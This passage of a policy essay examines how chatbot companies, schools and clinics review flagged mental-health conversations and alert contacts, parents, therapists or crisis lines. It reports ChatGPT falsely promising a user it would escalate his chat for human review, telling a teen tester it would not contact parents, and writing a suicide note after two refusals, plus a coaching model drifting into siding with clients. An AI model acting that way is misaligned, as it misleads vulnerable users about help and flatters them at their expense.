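Information can more safely move from contractors to the company. In its guide for Lily contractors, OpenAI tells them to escalate chats with potential safety concerns. A contractor who comes across a suicide plan should pass it on, whatever they were hired to do. The company then needs a way to quickly trace the chat to an account that the contractor can't see, since the user may have written the message long before the contractor opened it.

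### How long access should last

A reviewer's access to a chat should end when they close the case, even if the company keeps the chat longer. If the user appeals a ban, a different employee can open the chat. A new flag may also be a good reason to look at an old one, because a pattern over several months can change what a message seems to mean.

Dismissed flags are harder to handle. Deleting them promptly removes a false statement about someone's mind. But if the company keeps no record, the novelist from the earlier example will trigger a new flag with each chapter, and another stranger will read it. A short note that a reviewer found fiction would spare the novelist most of those readings. The note should expire, and it shouldn't stop the software from detecting a real crisis.

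### Whether to tell the user

In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone what they had written. They evidently didn't expect a contractor to read it. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after the article was published. Google's Gemini includes a notice that humans review some saved chats.

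In the EU, a company that removes usernames from chats before sharing them with contractors must still notify users. According to Constantin, the Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them.

Users don't learn from a general notice that someone has read their own chat. Telling them beforehand, as OpenAI does before it reviews a possible trusted-contact alert, lets them explain what they meant. It may also frighten them into silence, and it would warn someone who is planning an attack. Telling them afterwards avoids most of these problems, and users who learn when a reviewer read their chat and whether the reviewer acted can still object. The notice should appear inside the account rather than in an email, which a partner or parent might see first. If the police are investigating,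 the notice may have to wait.

Companies also have to stop their chatbots from promising human reviews that won't happen. When Brooks, who had by then recovered from his delusion, asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. Futurism, citing Adler, explains that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor tell whether the system had flagged anything. A suicidal user who got the same answer might wait for help instead of phoning someone.

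### How review goes wrong

Hospitals have repeatedly caught employees looking up famous patients' records, and a database of chats would be at least as tempting. Opening a chat without a flag, an appeal or a report to justify it is a sign of this kind of snooping. Access logs can reveal it afterwards, but it is better to prevent it by having the system assign cases and not letting reviewers search by name.

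Copied excerpts are harder to trace. Contractors on OpenAI projects post examples in Slack, a workplace messaging service, to ask one another whether AI wrote them. Copilot contractors discussed users' requests on an internal message board, and Cox obtained real prompts and pictures from that project. The public had good reason to know what he reported, but a contractor with worse motives could have taken the same material. Reviewers need second opinions, so the company should let them invite a colleague into the case itself instead of pasting excerpts elsewhere.

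Contractors who secretly put a user's words into an outside AI service create another copy of them. OpenAI's rules for the people who check other contractors' work forbid even AI translation and the writing tool Grammarly. A safety team that bans such tools has to provide its own translation. Otherwise, a reviewer who can't read the user's language will have to guess or break the rule.

A backlog can grow quickly even when a team is only slightly too small. Suppose 11,335 flags arrive each week and the reviewers can read 10,000. After four weeks, 5,340 chats are waiting. If the team reads them in order, a new flag waits nearly four days, which is too late to help someone who wrote "tonight". Reading the highest scores first helps, but only if the software scores serious messages highly. Managers should track how long the most urgent cases waited, because thousands of quickly dismissed false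 alarms can make the average wait look short.

The work can also harm the people who do it. One Copilot contractor wrote "I recoiled" after seeing pro-anorexia content. Microsoft's contractors were there to judge image quality, with instructions to trust their gut reaction about which edit looked better. They may have had little preparation for what they saw, whereas a company that hires safety reviewers knows from the start that they will read about suicide all day.

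Automation doesn't necessarily end this harm, because people have to label distressing text before software can learn to recognise it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on the outsourced workers who labelled such text to make ChatGPT less toxic.

Reviewers need shorter shifts on the most distressing material, the right to hand a case to someone else, and a counsellor they can talk to without breaking confidentiality. These measures also protect users, since an exhausted reviewer is more likely to dismiss a real plan. But shorter shifts require more reviewers, so more strangers read users' chats. This is another reason to reduce false flags first.

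## Alerting parents, schools and chosen contacts

A reviewer who decides that a user is in danger can't visit them in person, but someone close to the user might be able to. To alert that person, the company has to know who they are and have some reason to think the user would accept their help. Since May 2026, OpenAI has addressed this for adults by asking them in advance whom to contact.

### How a trusted contact gets an alert

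Suppose a user named Nadia chooses her brother as her contact. She enters his email address and, optionally, his phone number in her ChatGPT settings, and OpenAI sends him an invitation that explains the role. He must be an adult and accept within a week, but he doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If he declines or doesn't answer, OpenAI tells Nadia so that she can choose someone else. She can have only one contact at a time.

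Months later, software flags one of her conversations as a serious suicide concern. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her brother, encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the chat. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, her brother receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or inside ChatGPT. The message gives the general reason, asks him to check in with her and links to expert advice, but includes nothing she wrote.

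The later steps happen only if Nadia has been warned. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no warning can assume that the conversation won't go to human review and that the contact won't be told. This can only apply to review for this feature, since OpenAI also has people read chats flagged for threats to others. The trigger may also have narrowed, because the launch announcement referred to self-harm but the help page now mentions only suicide. The feature may therefore not cover someone who cuts themselves without wanting to die.

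### Why this alert is easier to defend

Nadia's consent is meaningful because she chose the recipient, knew roughly what he would hear, and agreed while she was well. People with recurring mental illness sometimes write instructions for their care during a future crisis, and naming a contact is a small version of that.

One objection is that Nadia may have wanted her brother alerted when she chose him in March, but may no longer want it when she is suicidal in November. The warning partly answers this, because she can phone him first and tell him in her own words, or keep typing and explain that she is writing a novel. She can also remove him in her settings, although OpenAI doesn't say whether removing him during the review would stop the alert.

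If a user has agreed to let the company alert her brother, the company should let her withdraw that consent. Her agreement is its justification for telling him, and it no longer justifies the alerts if she can't change her mind. Some people will be harmed because they withdraw consent and cut off help they need. But if a reviewer finds that someone is about to die, the company can still consider an emergency call, which doesn't depend on the same consent.

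The warning has a cost of its own, because a user who sees it once learns which sentences to avoid.

Keeping the alert short protects Nadia's privacy, but OpenAI has left out two facts that would reveal almost nothing more about her. The sample alert dates the conversation only as "recently", so her brother can't tell whether it happened an hour ago or yesterday. OpenAI also warns that its "systems" may misinterpret conversations, but doesn't mention that a trained person has read this one. He could reasonably take the alert for an automated guess and wait until the weekend to ring her.

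OpenAI has much less control over what Nadia's brother does next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, and to consider approaching another trusted person if they can't reach the user. This is sensible in an emergency, but it means that Nadia's mother or flatmate may hear about a conversation she agreed to share with one person. A brother doesn't have a doctor's duty of confidentiality, so users should know before they choose a contact that the contact may tell others.

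### Adults without a contact

The feature can't help people who don't name a contact. Some of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had no one they trusted to talk to, and many had turned to AI to avoid burdening someone. Both groups have a clear reason to leave the setting blank. OpenAI's announcement and help pages don't give the number of adults who have named a contact.

OpenAI also excludes accounts in shared workspaces, including ChatGPT Edu, which universities buy for their students. A 19-year-old who uses ChatGPT only through a university account therefore cannot add a trusted contact and is too old for parental controls. The exclusion may have a good reason, because an employer or university that runs a workspace has its own claims on the data in it. But a student in distress is unlikely to think about which account they are signed in to.

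The feature doesn't cover psychosis or mania either. Someone who hasn't slept for four nights and believes they have a mission may be in great danger without mentioning suicide. Extending the alerts to such cases would be difficult because "may have discussed suicide" describes something the person wrote, while "may be losing touch with reality" is closer to a diagnosis.

### What parents of teenagers receive

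OpenAI relies on linked accounts to alert parents of users aged 13 to 17. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other has to accept. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the events that may lead to an alert: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating that could endanger health, and the permanent closure of the teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is also gradually adding alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over concerns about violence.

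The alert includes the type of concern and any action taken against the account. Parents can't see the conversation, the chat history or the teenager's activity, and OpenAI's support staff won't give them a transcript. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent then gets a notice.

Reviewers decide whether to send the alerts about self-harm and eating. For violence, OpenAI says only that the review may follow a different process. This vagueness is worrying, because telling a father that his son's account was closed over violence is close to an accusation. A July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of OpenAI's parental controls page, says the violence alerts aren't meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. Software confuses these with real threats, so a person should check each case before a parent is alerted.

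OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts some false alarms as better than staying silent. This is probably right for most families, because the awkwardness of a mistaken alert is minor compared with the possible death of a child whose parent was not warned.

That reasoning is harder to apply to eating disorders, because they are much more common than suicidal planning. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If OpenAI sent an alert for every teenager with signs of it, more than one in five linked parents could get one. The company therefore has to decide how severe the signs must be before it alerts a parent. When Engadget asked for examples, OpenAI said only that any conversation indicating possible "serious self-harm" could lead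 to an alert.

The biggest difference from the adult feature is the lack of a warning. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe any message telling teenagers that the company may be about to contact their parents. In one exchange published in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT even told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and could trigger alerts. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's reviewers make the decision, but a 16-year-old would still feel lied to.

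A teenager has as strong a claim as an adult to know about an alert, though a weaker claim to veto it. Warning them before it is sent would let them talk to their parent first, or tell the reviewer that home isn't safe.

### The October 2026 test

The institute, part of the American children's media group Common Sense Media, ran two different tests of the parental alerts, and journalists tended to report the two as one.

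*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test that used more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, each registered to a teenager and linked to a parent's account before the first message. Testers played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who cut herself, a 17-year-old restricting her food and a 16-year-old who was purging. Each conversation ran for a set time, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or an hour for two of the characters. None of the parent accounts received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit disclosures, such as one tester's message that she just needed a plan to end it.

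The widely reported figure of two alerts in 450 prompts comes from the other test. Over several weeks, staff asked a standard set of questions before and after OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August, using a different account each time.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
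| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on that topic |

Two alerts in 450 prompts doesn't amount to a failure rate above 99%, because almost half of the prompts didn't warrant a crisis resource, others concerned conditions that the alerts don't cover, and a parent doesn't need a separate email for every message about the same crisis. The alerts also seem to have become faster. In November 2025, according to Engadget, Common Sense Media had waited from 24 to more than 48 hours for them, when they came at all.

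The zero on new accounts is harder to explain away. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that linking takes several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI uses that time to check the parent's identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult, which is a good reason for the delay. The Youth AI Safety Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer, and that it stood by its conclusion. It didn't say how many accounts were in each group or how long after linking each conversation started, and those details would settle the argument.

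The institute thinks alerts depend on how much sensitive material an account has built up, not on how serious any single message is. Its evidence fits both that theory and OpenAI's explanation, because the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of conversations about self-harm and had also been linked for weeks. Telling the two apart would require disclosing a crisis from an account that had been linked for a month and used only for homework. The institute didn't test such an account, but it could be right to warn that a teenager with that kind of history may be no better protected than its new accounts.

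Still, OpenAI's explanation can't account for the pre-launch alert that came three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, since OpenAI says linking takes only about three hours. Even if the delay explains every case where a new account produced no alert, it is a serious gap. Many parents will link accounts on the evening they first become frightened, so the hours before activation may matter most. The settings page should tell them plainly that alerts aren't working yet.

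The institute has said that some of its funding comes from the companies whose products it evaluates. This is less of a concern here because the institute did not praise OpenAI.

OpenAI published its own first report on teenage use on the same day. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. These figures are mildly reassuring about overuse but are of little help in judging safety alerts. A small group could talk to ChatGPT for half the night while the average stayed under 15 minutes, and if ten million teenagers used it, 2% would be 200,000.

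Alerts reach only families who have linked accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first, to find out whether they leave teenagers better off. That seems right, because even an accurate alert can make things worse for a teenager, depending on who reads it.

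### What other companies send to parents

Meta's alerts to supervising parents are the most similar to OpenAI's. Meta sends them even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, which will produce more false alarms and makes it more important for the message to state that the intent is unclear.

Character.AI sends parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the service and which characters they talked to, but it doesn't include chat content or crisis alerts. The summary has mattered less since November 2025, when the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. Google lets parents decide whether a child can use Gemini, but doesn't mention alerting them in a crisis in its account of its mental health work.

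These companies send parents less than OpenAI does, and for some teenagers that is safer.

### When the recipient is the danger

In the institute's test, the tester posed as Amara, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. If the software had flagged that chat correctly and a reviewer had followed the normal procedure, the alert would have gone to him. No alert arrived, so the test did not show what OpenAI's reviewers would have done.

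A teenager can link to only one adult, and OpenAI's help page mentions no substitute. When it launched the controls, the company said it was working out when to call emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent, but that wouldn't cover Amara's case, because her father could have been reached. A reviewer who reads about abuse should be able to withhold the alert from the parent and send it to someone else. The simplest way would be to let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a grandparent, when they link accounts.

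Teenagers could invent abuse to keep an alert from their parents, and a reviewer with only a chat to go on will sometimes believe them. But under this rule the alert would still go to another adult, such as an aunt, so they would gain little by lying, whereas disbelieving a true account could get someone badly hurt.

Milder versions of this problem are more common. An eating disorder specialist told Engadget that family involvement is among the most effective treatments for adolescents, but that some parents contribute to the illness. For example, a mother who praises her daughter's weight loss may not take an alert about disordered eating the way OpenAI intends.

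An alert that doesn't mention a teenager's sexuality can still lead his parents to discover it. A boy might write that he wants to die because his parents will throw him out if they learn he is gay. OpenAI would tell them only about the self-harm concern, but they would want to know why, and they could ask for his phone and read the chat. Gay and transgender teenagers report suicidal thoughts more often than their classmates do, so this won't be a rare case. The alert should advise parents against searching the phone, and a reviewer who sees that the boy fears being thrown out should consider contacting another adult instead.

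Adults can face the same danger from a partner. A controlling boyfriend could insist on being Nadia's trusted contact, and her consent would then mean very little. He could use an alert against her in an argument or a custody case. Removing him isn't discreet either, since he might receive a notice of removal. According to OpenAI's help page, a contact can receive this notice for several reasons, including age, which gives Nadia some deniability but perhaps not enough. She also can't quietly add a friend, because she can have only one contact.

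A company could easily fix most of this by not telling contacts when a user removes them. When the warning appears, it could also offer Nadia a helpline instead of the person she named. A partner reading over her shoulder would see the warning too, so its wording should be as plain and brief as the alert itself.

### Schools that read pupils' prompts

A school may see what a pupil types into a chatbot without the chatbot company's involvement. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that scans what pupils write and search for on school devices and accounts, at any hour. GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed sell similar tools. Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times and Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press reported in 2025 that about 1,500 school districts, with some six million pupils, used Gaggle.

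Gaggle's software looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying and violence, and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. If the reviewers think it might be serious, they alert the officials the school has chosen. They phone in urgent cases, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the pupil. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) studied the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that 12 offered monitoring around the clock but only six described a human review team.

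| | Trusted contact | Parent with a linked account | School using Gaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it? | The user and the contact | The parent and the teenager | The school |
| Does the user get a warning each time? | Yes | OpenAI describes none | No |
| What does the recipient see? | The general reason | The type of concern and any account action | A screenshot of what the pupil wrote |
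| Can the user stop it? | Yes, by removing the contact | Yes, but the parent gets a notice | Only by using another device and account |

If a teenager writes to ChatGPT on a school laptop, OpenAI would therefore refuse to show the transcript to the teenager's parents, while Gaggle could send a screenshot of the message to the deputy head. In the autumn of 2025, a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, asked ChatGPT on a school device how to kill a friend in class. Gaggle flagged the question, and police arrested the boy, who said he had been trolling.

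Many of the flags are false alarms. In a later report for the Associated Press, Lurye found that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. By that measure, only a little over a third of the alerts were real concerns, even after Gaggle's reviewers had checked them. A district could decide that this rate justifies a counsellor's time, but it is a poor basis for calling a child out of class in front of everyone.

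Evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal. School staff describe reaching pupils in time because of an alert, and some of those accounts are probably true. But Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues (2023), at the research institute RAND, found little evidence of either benefits or harms, and no study had properly examined how these tools affect suicide prevention. Lurye reported that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. We can't count these as successes or failures without knowing what happened to the children afterwards.

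The harm to pupils' privacy is easier to document. Bryan and Lurye asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, and the district sent them almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Pupils had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and suicide, and some of the documents were role-play sessions with AI chatbots. Anyone with the link could also view screenshots without a password. The district had collected thousands of private writings in one place, and somebody answering a routine request released them by mistake.

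Schools are unusually exposed to that kind of mistake. Unlike chatbot companies, public schools in the United States have to answer public records requests. FERPA, the federal law on pupils' records, also lets parents inspect the education records of children under 18, and a screenshot that a school keeps about a named pupil probably counts as an education record. So when OpenAI refuses to give parents a transcript, they could get the same words by asking the school.

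For a pupil who isn't out at home, school monitoring is more dangerous than a linked account. In the Vancouver files, Bryan and Lurye found at least six pupils whose writing about being gay or transgender had reached school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The district later dropped Gaggle. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, reported that 29% of LGBTQ+ students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew.

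A school that decides to monitor should send flags about self-harm to a counsellor first, and keep them away from staff who handle discipline. The counsellor can talk to the pupil before deciding what to tell the parents, and can usually tell them about the danger without showing them the flagged text. Once the counsellor has acted, the school rarely needs the screenshot. The reporters in Vancouver would have learned far less from a short note of what happened. Schools may have legal duties to keep some records, so they should decide how long to keep them before turning on the software.

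Schools should also decide who will respond to alerts at night. Scanning a pupil's laptop at 2 a.m. is of little use if the counsellor doesn't see the alert until 8 a.m. A school that can't staff those hours may do more good by putting a crisis line on the laptop's home screen.

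## Sharing flags with clinicians and crisis services

Unlike most parents and friends, therapists and crisis counsellors assess suicide risk for a living, which may make them suitable recipients for a flag. The merits of sharing one with them depend largely on how it reaches them. A therapist may supply an AI tool and get alerts about their own patients. A consumer chatbot may offer to connect a user with a crisis line and let the user decide. Or a chatbot company may contact a service without asking the user. The therapist already knows the patient and usually works under confidentiality rules such as HIPAA. A crisis counsellor is usually dealing with a stranger, who may not want to talk if the company made the contact.

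### A coaching tool that alerts the therapist

Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, offers their clients an AI coach to use between sessions. The coach helps clients reflect and practise skills from therapy. It is instructed not to diagnose, change treatment or handle a crisis. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised the coach over ten months and 352,649 conversations.

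Two language models process each message at the same time. One writes the coach's reply, and the other looks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. The separate check is useful because the coach's behavior can change over time. Grow's reviewers found that the coach increasingly sided with clients in their quarrels as it remembered more of what they had said.

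If the concern is mild, the system checks in with the client. It might ask someone who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home. If a client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows the number for 988 (the American suicide and crisis line) and sends an alert to the therapist's online portal. The therapist then decides whether to restore access.

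Therapists can read their clients' coaching conversations even when nothing has triggered an alert, and can switch the coach off for one client or all of them. Besides therapists, only designated quality-assurance staff may read individual conversations. Another model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers read a selection. They prioritize safety events, take more of the long or low-scoring conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones. Through these reviews, they found that the system was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, and Grow adjusted the thresholds.

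According to the scoring model, clients' language was more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and clients were more motivated or ready to act by the end of 64.9%. Human reviewers found low quality about four times as often in conversations the model had marked as poor as in the rest.

The sorting works better than chance, but none of this shows that the tool keeps anyone safe. The paper doesn't give the rates behind "four times as often", which could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. The study had no comparison group, and people may well end a supportive conversation in a better mood than they began it. Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations the system paused, how many crises it missed, how soon therapists opened the alerts or what happened to the clients. Three of the five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates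 with it on research. They could answer some of these questions with data they already have. For example, reviewers could use the random sample to estimate how many crises the safety model misses.

### Whether the therapist should see everything

The best argument for full transcripts is that patients tell software things they don't tell clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. A therapist whose patient says everything is fine would ask different questions after reading what the patient wrote the day before.

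But some of those people may have been honest with the app because nobody else saw what they told it. If the app passes it all on to the clinician, these people may start telling the app, too, that everything is fine.

Few therapists would have time to read everything anyway. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, and real alerts would be rare. If Grow's clients resemble users of Ash, the mental health chatbot, about 1% of their conversations, or roughly 3,500 in ten months, would contain suicidal thoughts or self-harm. More than 12,500 of Grow's therapists have at least one client using the coach, so on average each would get a real alert about once every three years, too rarely for most to have a routine for handling it.

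Therapists who can see the chats also become responsible for noticing what is in them. A portal may record that an alert arrived at 2 a.m. and that the therapist opened it at 9, and a bereaved family could reasonably ask why nobody looked sooner. A court might sympathise with a therapist who was asleep but still want to know what the patient had been led to expect. Some therapists will protect themselves by switching the coach off for everyone. Others may send patients to hospital more readily, which many patients fear.

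A clinic can reduce this problem by telling patients when someone reads alerts and by sending night-time alerts to a clinician on duty. Lyra Health provides mental health care through employers, and its announcement *Introducing Lyra AI* (2025) describes an AI tool with live monitoring by human providers and a quick connection to a care team that works around the clock. The tool was a pilot at the time, and the announcement gives no response times. Lyra also advertises that the tool helps HR departments spot trends early, so an employee might want to know where those trends come from before confiding in it.

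Sending the therapist only the flag and the passage that caused it would be a better default than full access, with the rest of the conversation kept closed until the patient agrees to share it. A reviewer who has never met the user needs the surrounding messages to interpret a flag, but a therapist can call the patient and ask. If the patient doesn't answer, the therapist should be able to read more of the conversation.

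### Whether people hide what they expect others to share

*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) reports why 66 therapy clients hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which clients expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame mattered too, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

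McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 39% (191 people) had not told the professional about the thoughts. Their most common reason, which 133 of them (about 70%) chose, was doubt that the professional would keep it confidential. The paper reports this as 25.9% because it divides by the whole sample, although the question was only for people who had not told the professional. Two-thirds of the whole sample said they would be more likely to speak if they knew it would stay confidential. The respondents were mostly girls and young women, with a median age of 17, and they chose their answers from a fixed list, so the exact percentages may not apply to other patients.

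Embarrassment, as well as concern about confidentiality, can stop patients from confiding in clinicians. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about 37% of people who had been suicidal, in each of two American samples, had withheld it from a clinician. The study also covered depression, abuse and sexual assault. Among people who had withheld any of the four, over 70% said they were embarrassed, and more than half didn't want to be judged or lectured. Confidentiality does little for a patient who is embarrassed in front of the therapist. That patient might well confide in a chatbot, but not if their therapist would see what they wrote.

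Some fears come from not knowing the rules. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a university counsellor because they were away from home and didn't know the local reporting laws. A clinic could help by explaining, before the first chat, what triggers an alert, who reads it and what usually happens next. But explanation won't reassure everyone, because some fears come from experience. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed TikTok posts. Some posters described going to hospital after being honest with a clinician and suggested that they regretted their honesty.

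Patients who hide their thoughts can look as if they are doing well. *When the clinician becomes the manager* argues that patients who expect to be controlled if they are honest may stay in treatment, complete a safety plan and seem cooperative while hiding that they intend to die. Similar concealment could distort Grow's figures. Once clients learn that despairing words pause the chat, some may end their chats with more hopeful words, which would raise the share of hopeful endings.

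All of this research concerns what people tell other people, and most of it relies on the motives they report. A provider like Grow could test the point directly by randomly assigning consenting patients to share either full transcripts or only alerts with their therapist, telling the patients which will be shared, and comparing how often each group mentions suicidal thoughts.

### What sharing could have done for Sophie Rottenberg

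Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her therapist, her best friend, and the parents she had moved back in with did not know how bad things were. She had told ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry using a prompt from Reddit. Her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations months after her death.

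It is hard to read about those pages without wishing that someone had seen them. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, so an alert to her parents would have reached people unusually able to help. There was a clear moment to send one, when she asked ChatGPT to write her a suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote the note when she asked a third time. A request like that is much better evidence of danger than a classifier score. If a reviewer had read her request and someone had phoned the house, she might be alive.

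OpenAI could have routinely shared flags with Rottenberg's therapist only if it knew who the therapist was. If the therapist had given her a supervised chatbot coach instead, Rottenberg could have kept talking to Harry. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could switch to a general chatbot, though in their experience clients see the value of a supervised one. That may be true of most clients, but a patient hiding suicidal thoughts from her therapist has a good reason to prefer a chatbot whose conversations the therapist can't read.

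OpenAI's trusted contacts feature didn't exist yet, and she might not have used it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter nor her editor had seen a notice about the feature, and that ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested a colleague was thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up.

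Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, thinks that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with people. Nobody can know this, and some people told no one even before chatbots were common, including about 16% of the young Australians in the 2020 survey. Reiley could still be right about her daughter, who had people around her and a chatbot that was always available.

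The case supports sending an emergency alert when a user requests a suicide note, once a human has read the request. It is weak evidence for routinely sending chats to clinicians, since Rottenberg may have written so openly only because she thought nobody else would read it. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else, rather than only advising her to seek professional help. It could then have helped her write a few sentences to her therapist and let her decide whether to send them, without OpenAI disclosing anything.

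### What a handover to a crisis line should carry

ChatGPT also gave Rottenberg the number for 988, but it is unclear whether she ever used it. Consumer chatbots still leave it to the user to contact a crisis line. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, its partner ThroughLine supplies local helplines that users can reach with one click, but OpenAI doesn't share conversations with the helplines, and their counsellors can't see users' accounts. Google's one-touch link opens a call, text, chat or website, and Jones Bell and Richardson don't describe any transfer of the conversation.

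Neither is a live handover, because the counsellor doesn't know the user is coming and the user has to start again. In 2025 OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, but its helpline page doesn't mention one. Care services such as Lyra's do offer live connections to staff.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that a stock referral can do harm, because a teenager who has just admitted distress for the first time may feel dismissed and not try again. The researchers want the chatbot to keep talking, ask directly about risk and help the user practise calling a crisis line. They don't test this approach, and several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.

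Crisis services have a better model for transfers, called a warm handoff. Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues (2026), in *Voices from the Field*, define it for calls between 988 and 911, the American emergency number. The call taker tells the caller about the transfer and tries to get consent, which takes more than announcing the transfer and treating silence as agreement. The call taker also stays on the line, shares only pertinent information and makes sure that someone has answered.

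A chatbot could follow the same steps, with a short note in place of the call taker's explanation:

| Information | Should the counsellor get it? |
|---|---|
| What the user wants help with tonight | Yes, in words the user has approved |
| Any plan or time the user has mentioned | Yes, if the user agrees, and quoted rather than summarised |
| Language, and whether the user can speak aloud | Yes, so that the right person answers |
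| Whether a human has checked the chat | Yes |
| Name, phone number and exact location | Only if the user adds them |
| Full transcript, old flags and safety summaries | No |

The rule on location matches what callers to 988 can expect. Since October 2024, American regulators have required mobile companies to route 988 calls to a nearby centre without revealing the caller's exact location. Scaffidi and colleagues explain that callers may speak more freely when they don't fear that someone will turn up uninvited. A chatbot that automatically attached an address to a flag would remove that protection.

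The user should be able to edit the note, remove parts of it, or go to the counsellor with no note at all. They should also be able to choose between phone and text, and to back out until someone answers. While they wait, the chatbot should keep talking to them. Nothing the counsellor hears should come back to the chatbot company.

Users also need to know whether a person or an AI will answer, so that someone who leaves a chatbot to find a human doesn't unknowingly reach another chatbot. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) studied a service in which AI drafts complete messages for counsellors to accept or edit. The paper suggests sending willing clients to an AI counsellor, with human help available if needed, and everyone else to a person.

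Crisis lines may not have enough staff to take users handed over by AI companies. NPR estimates that over 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If one in twenty accepted a handover, helplines around the world would get 67,500 extra contacts a week from one product. Scaffidi and colleagues describe existing burnout and high turnover among 988 counsellors. Google has promised helplines $30 million over three years. Companies that want to hand over users will probably have to pay for more counsellors first and start with a small trial.

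### Contacting a service without the user's agreement

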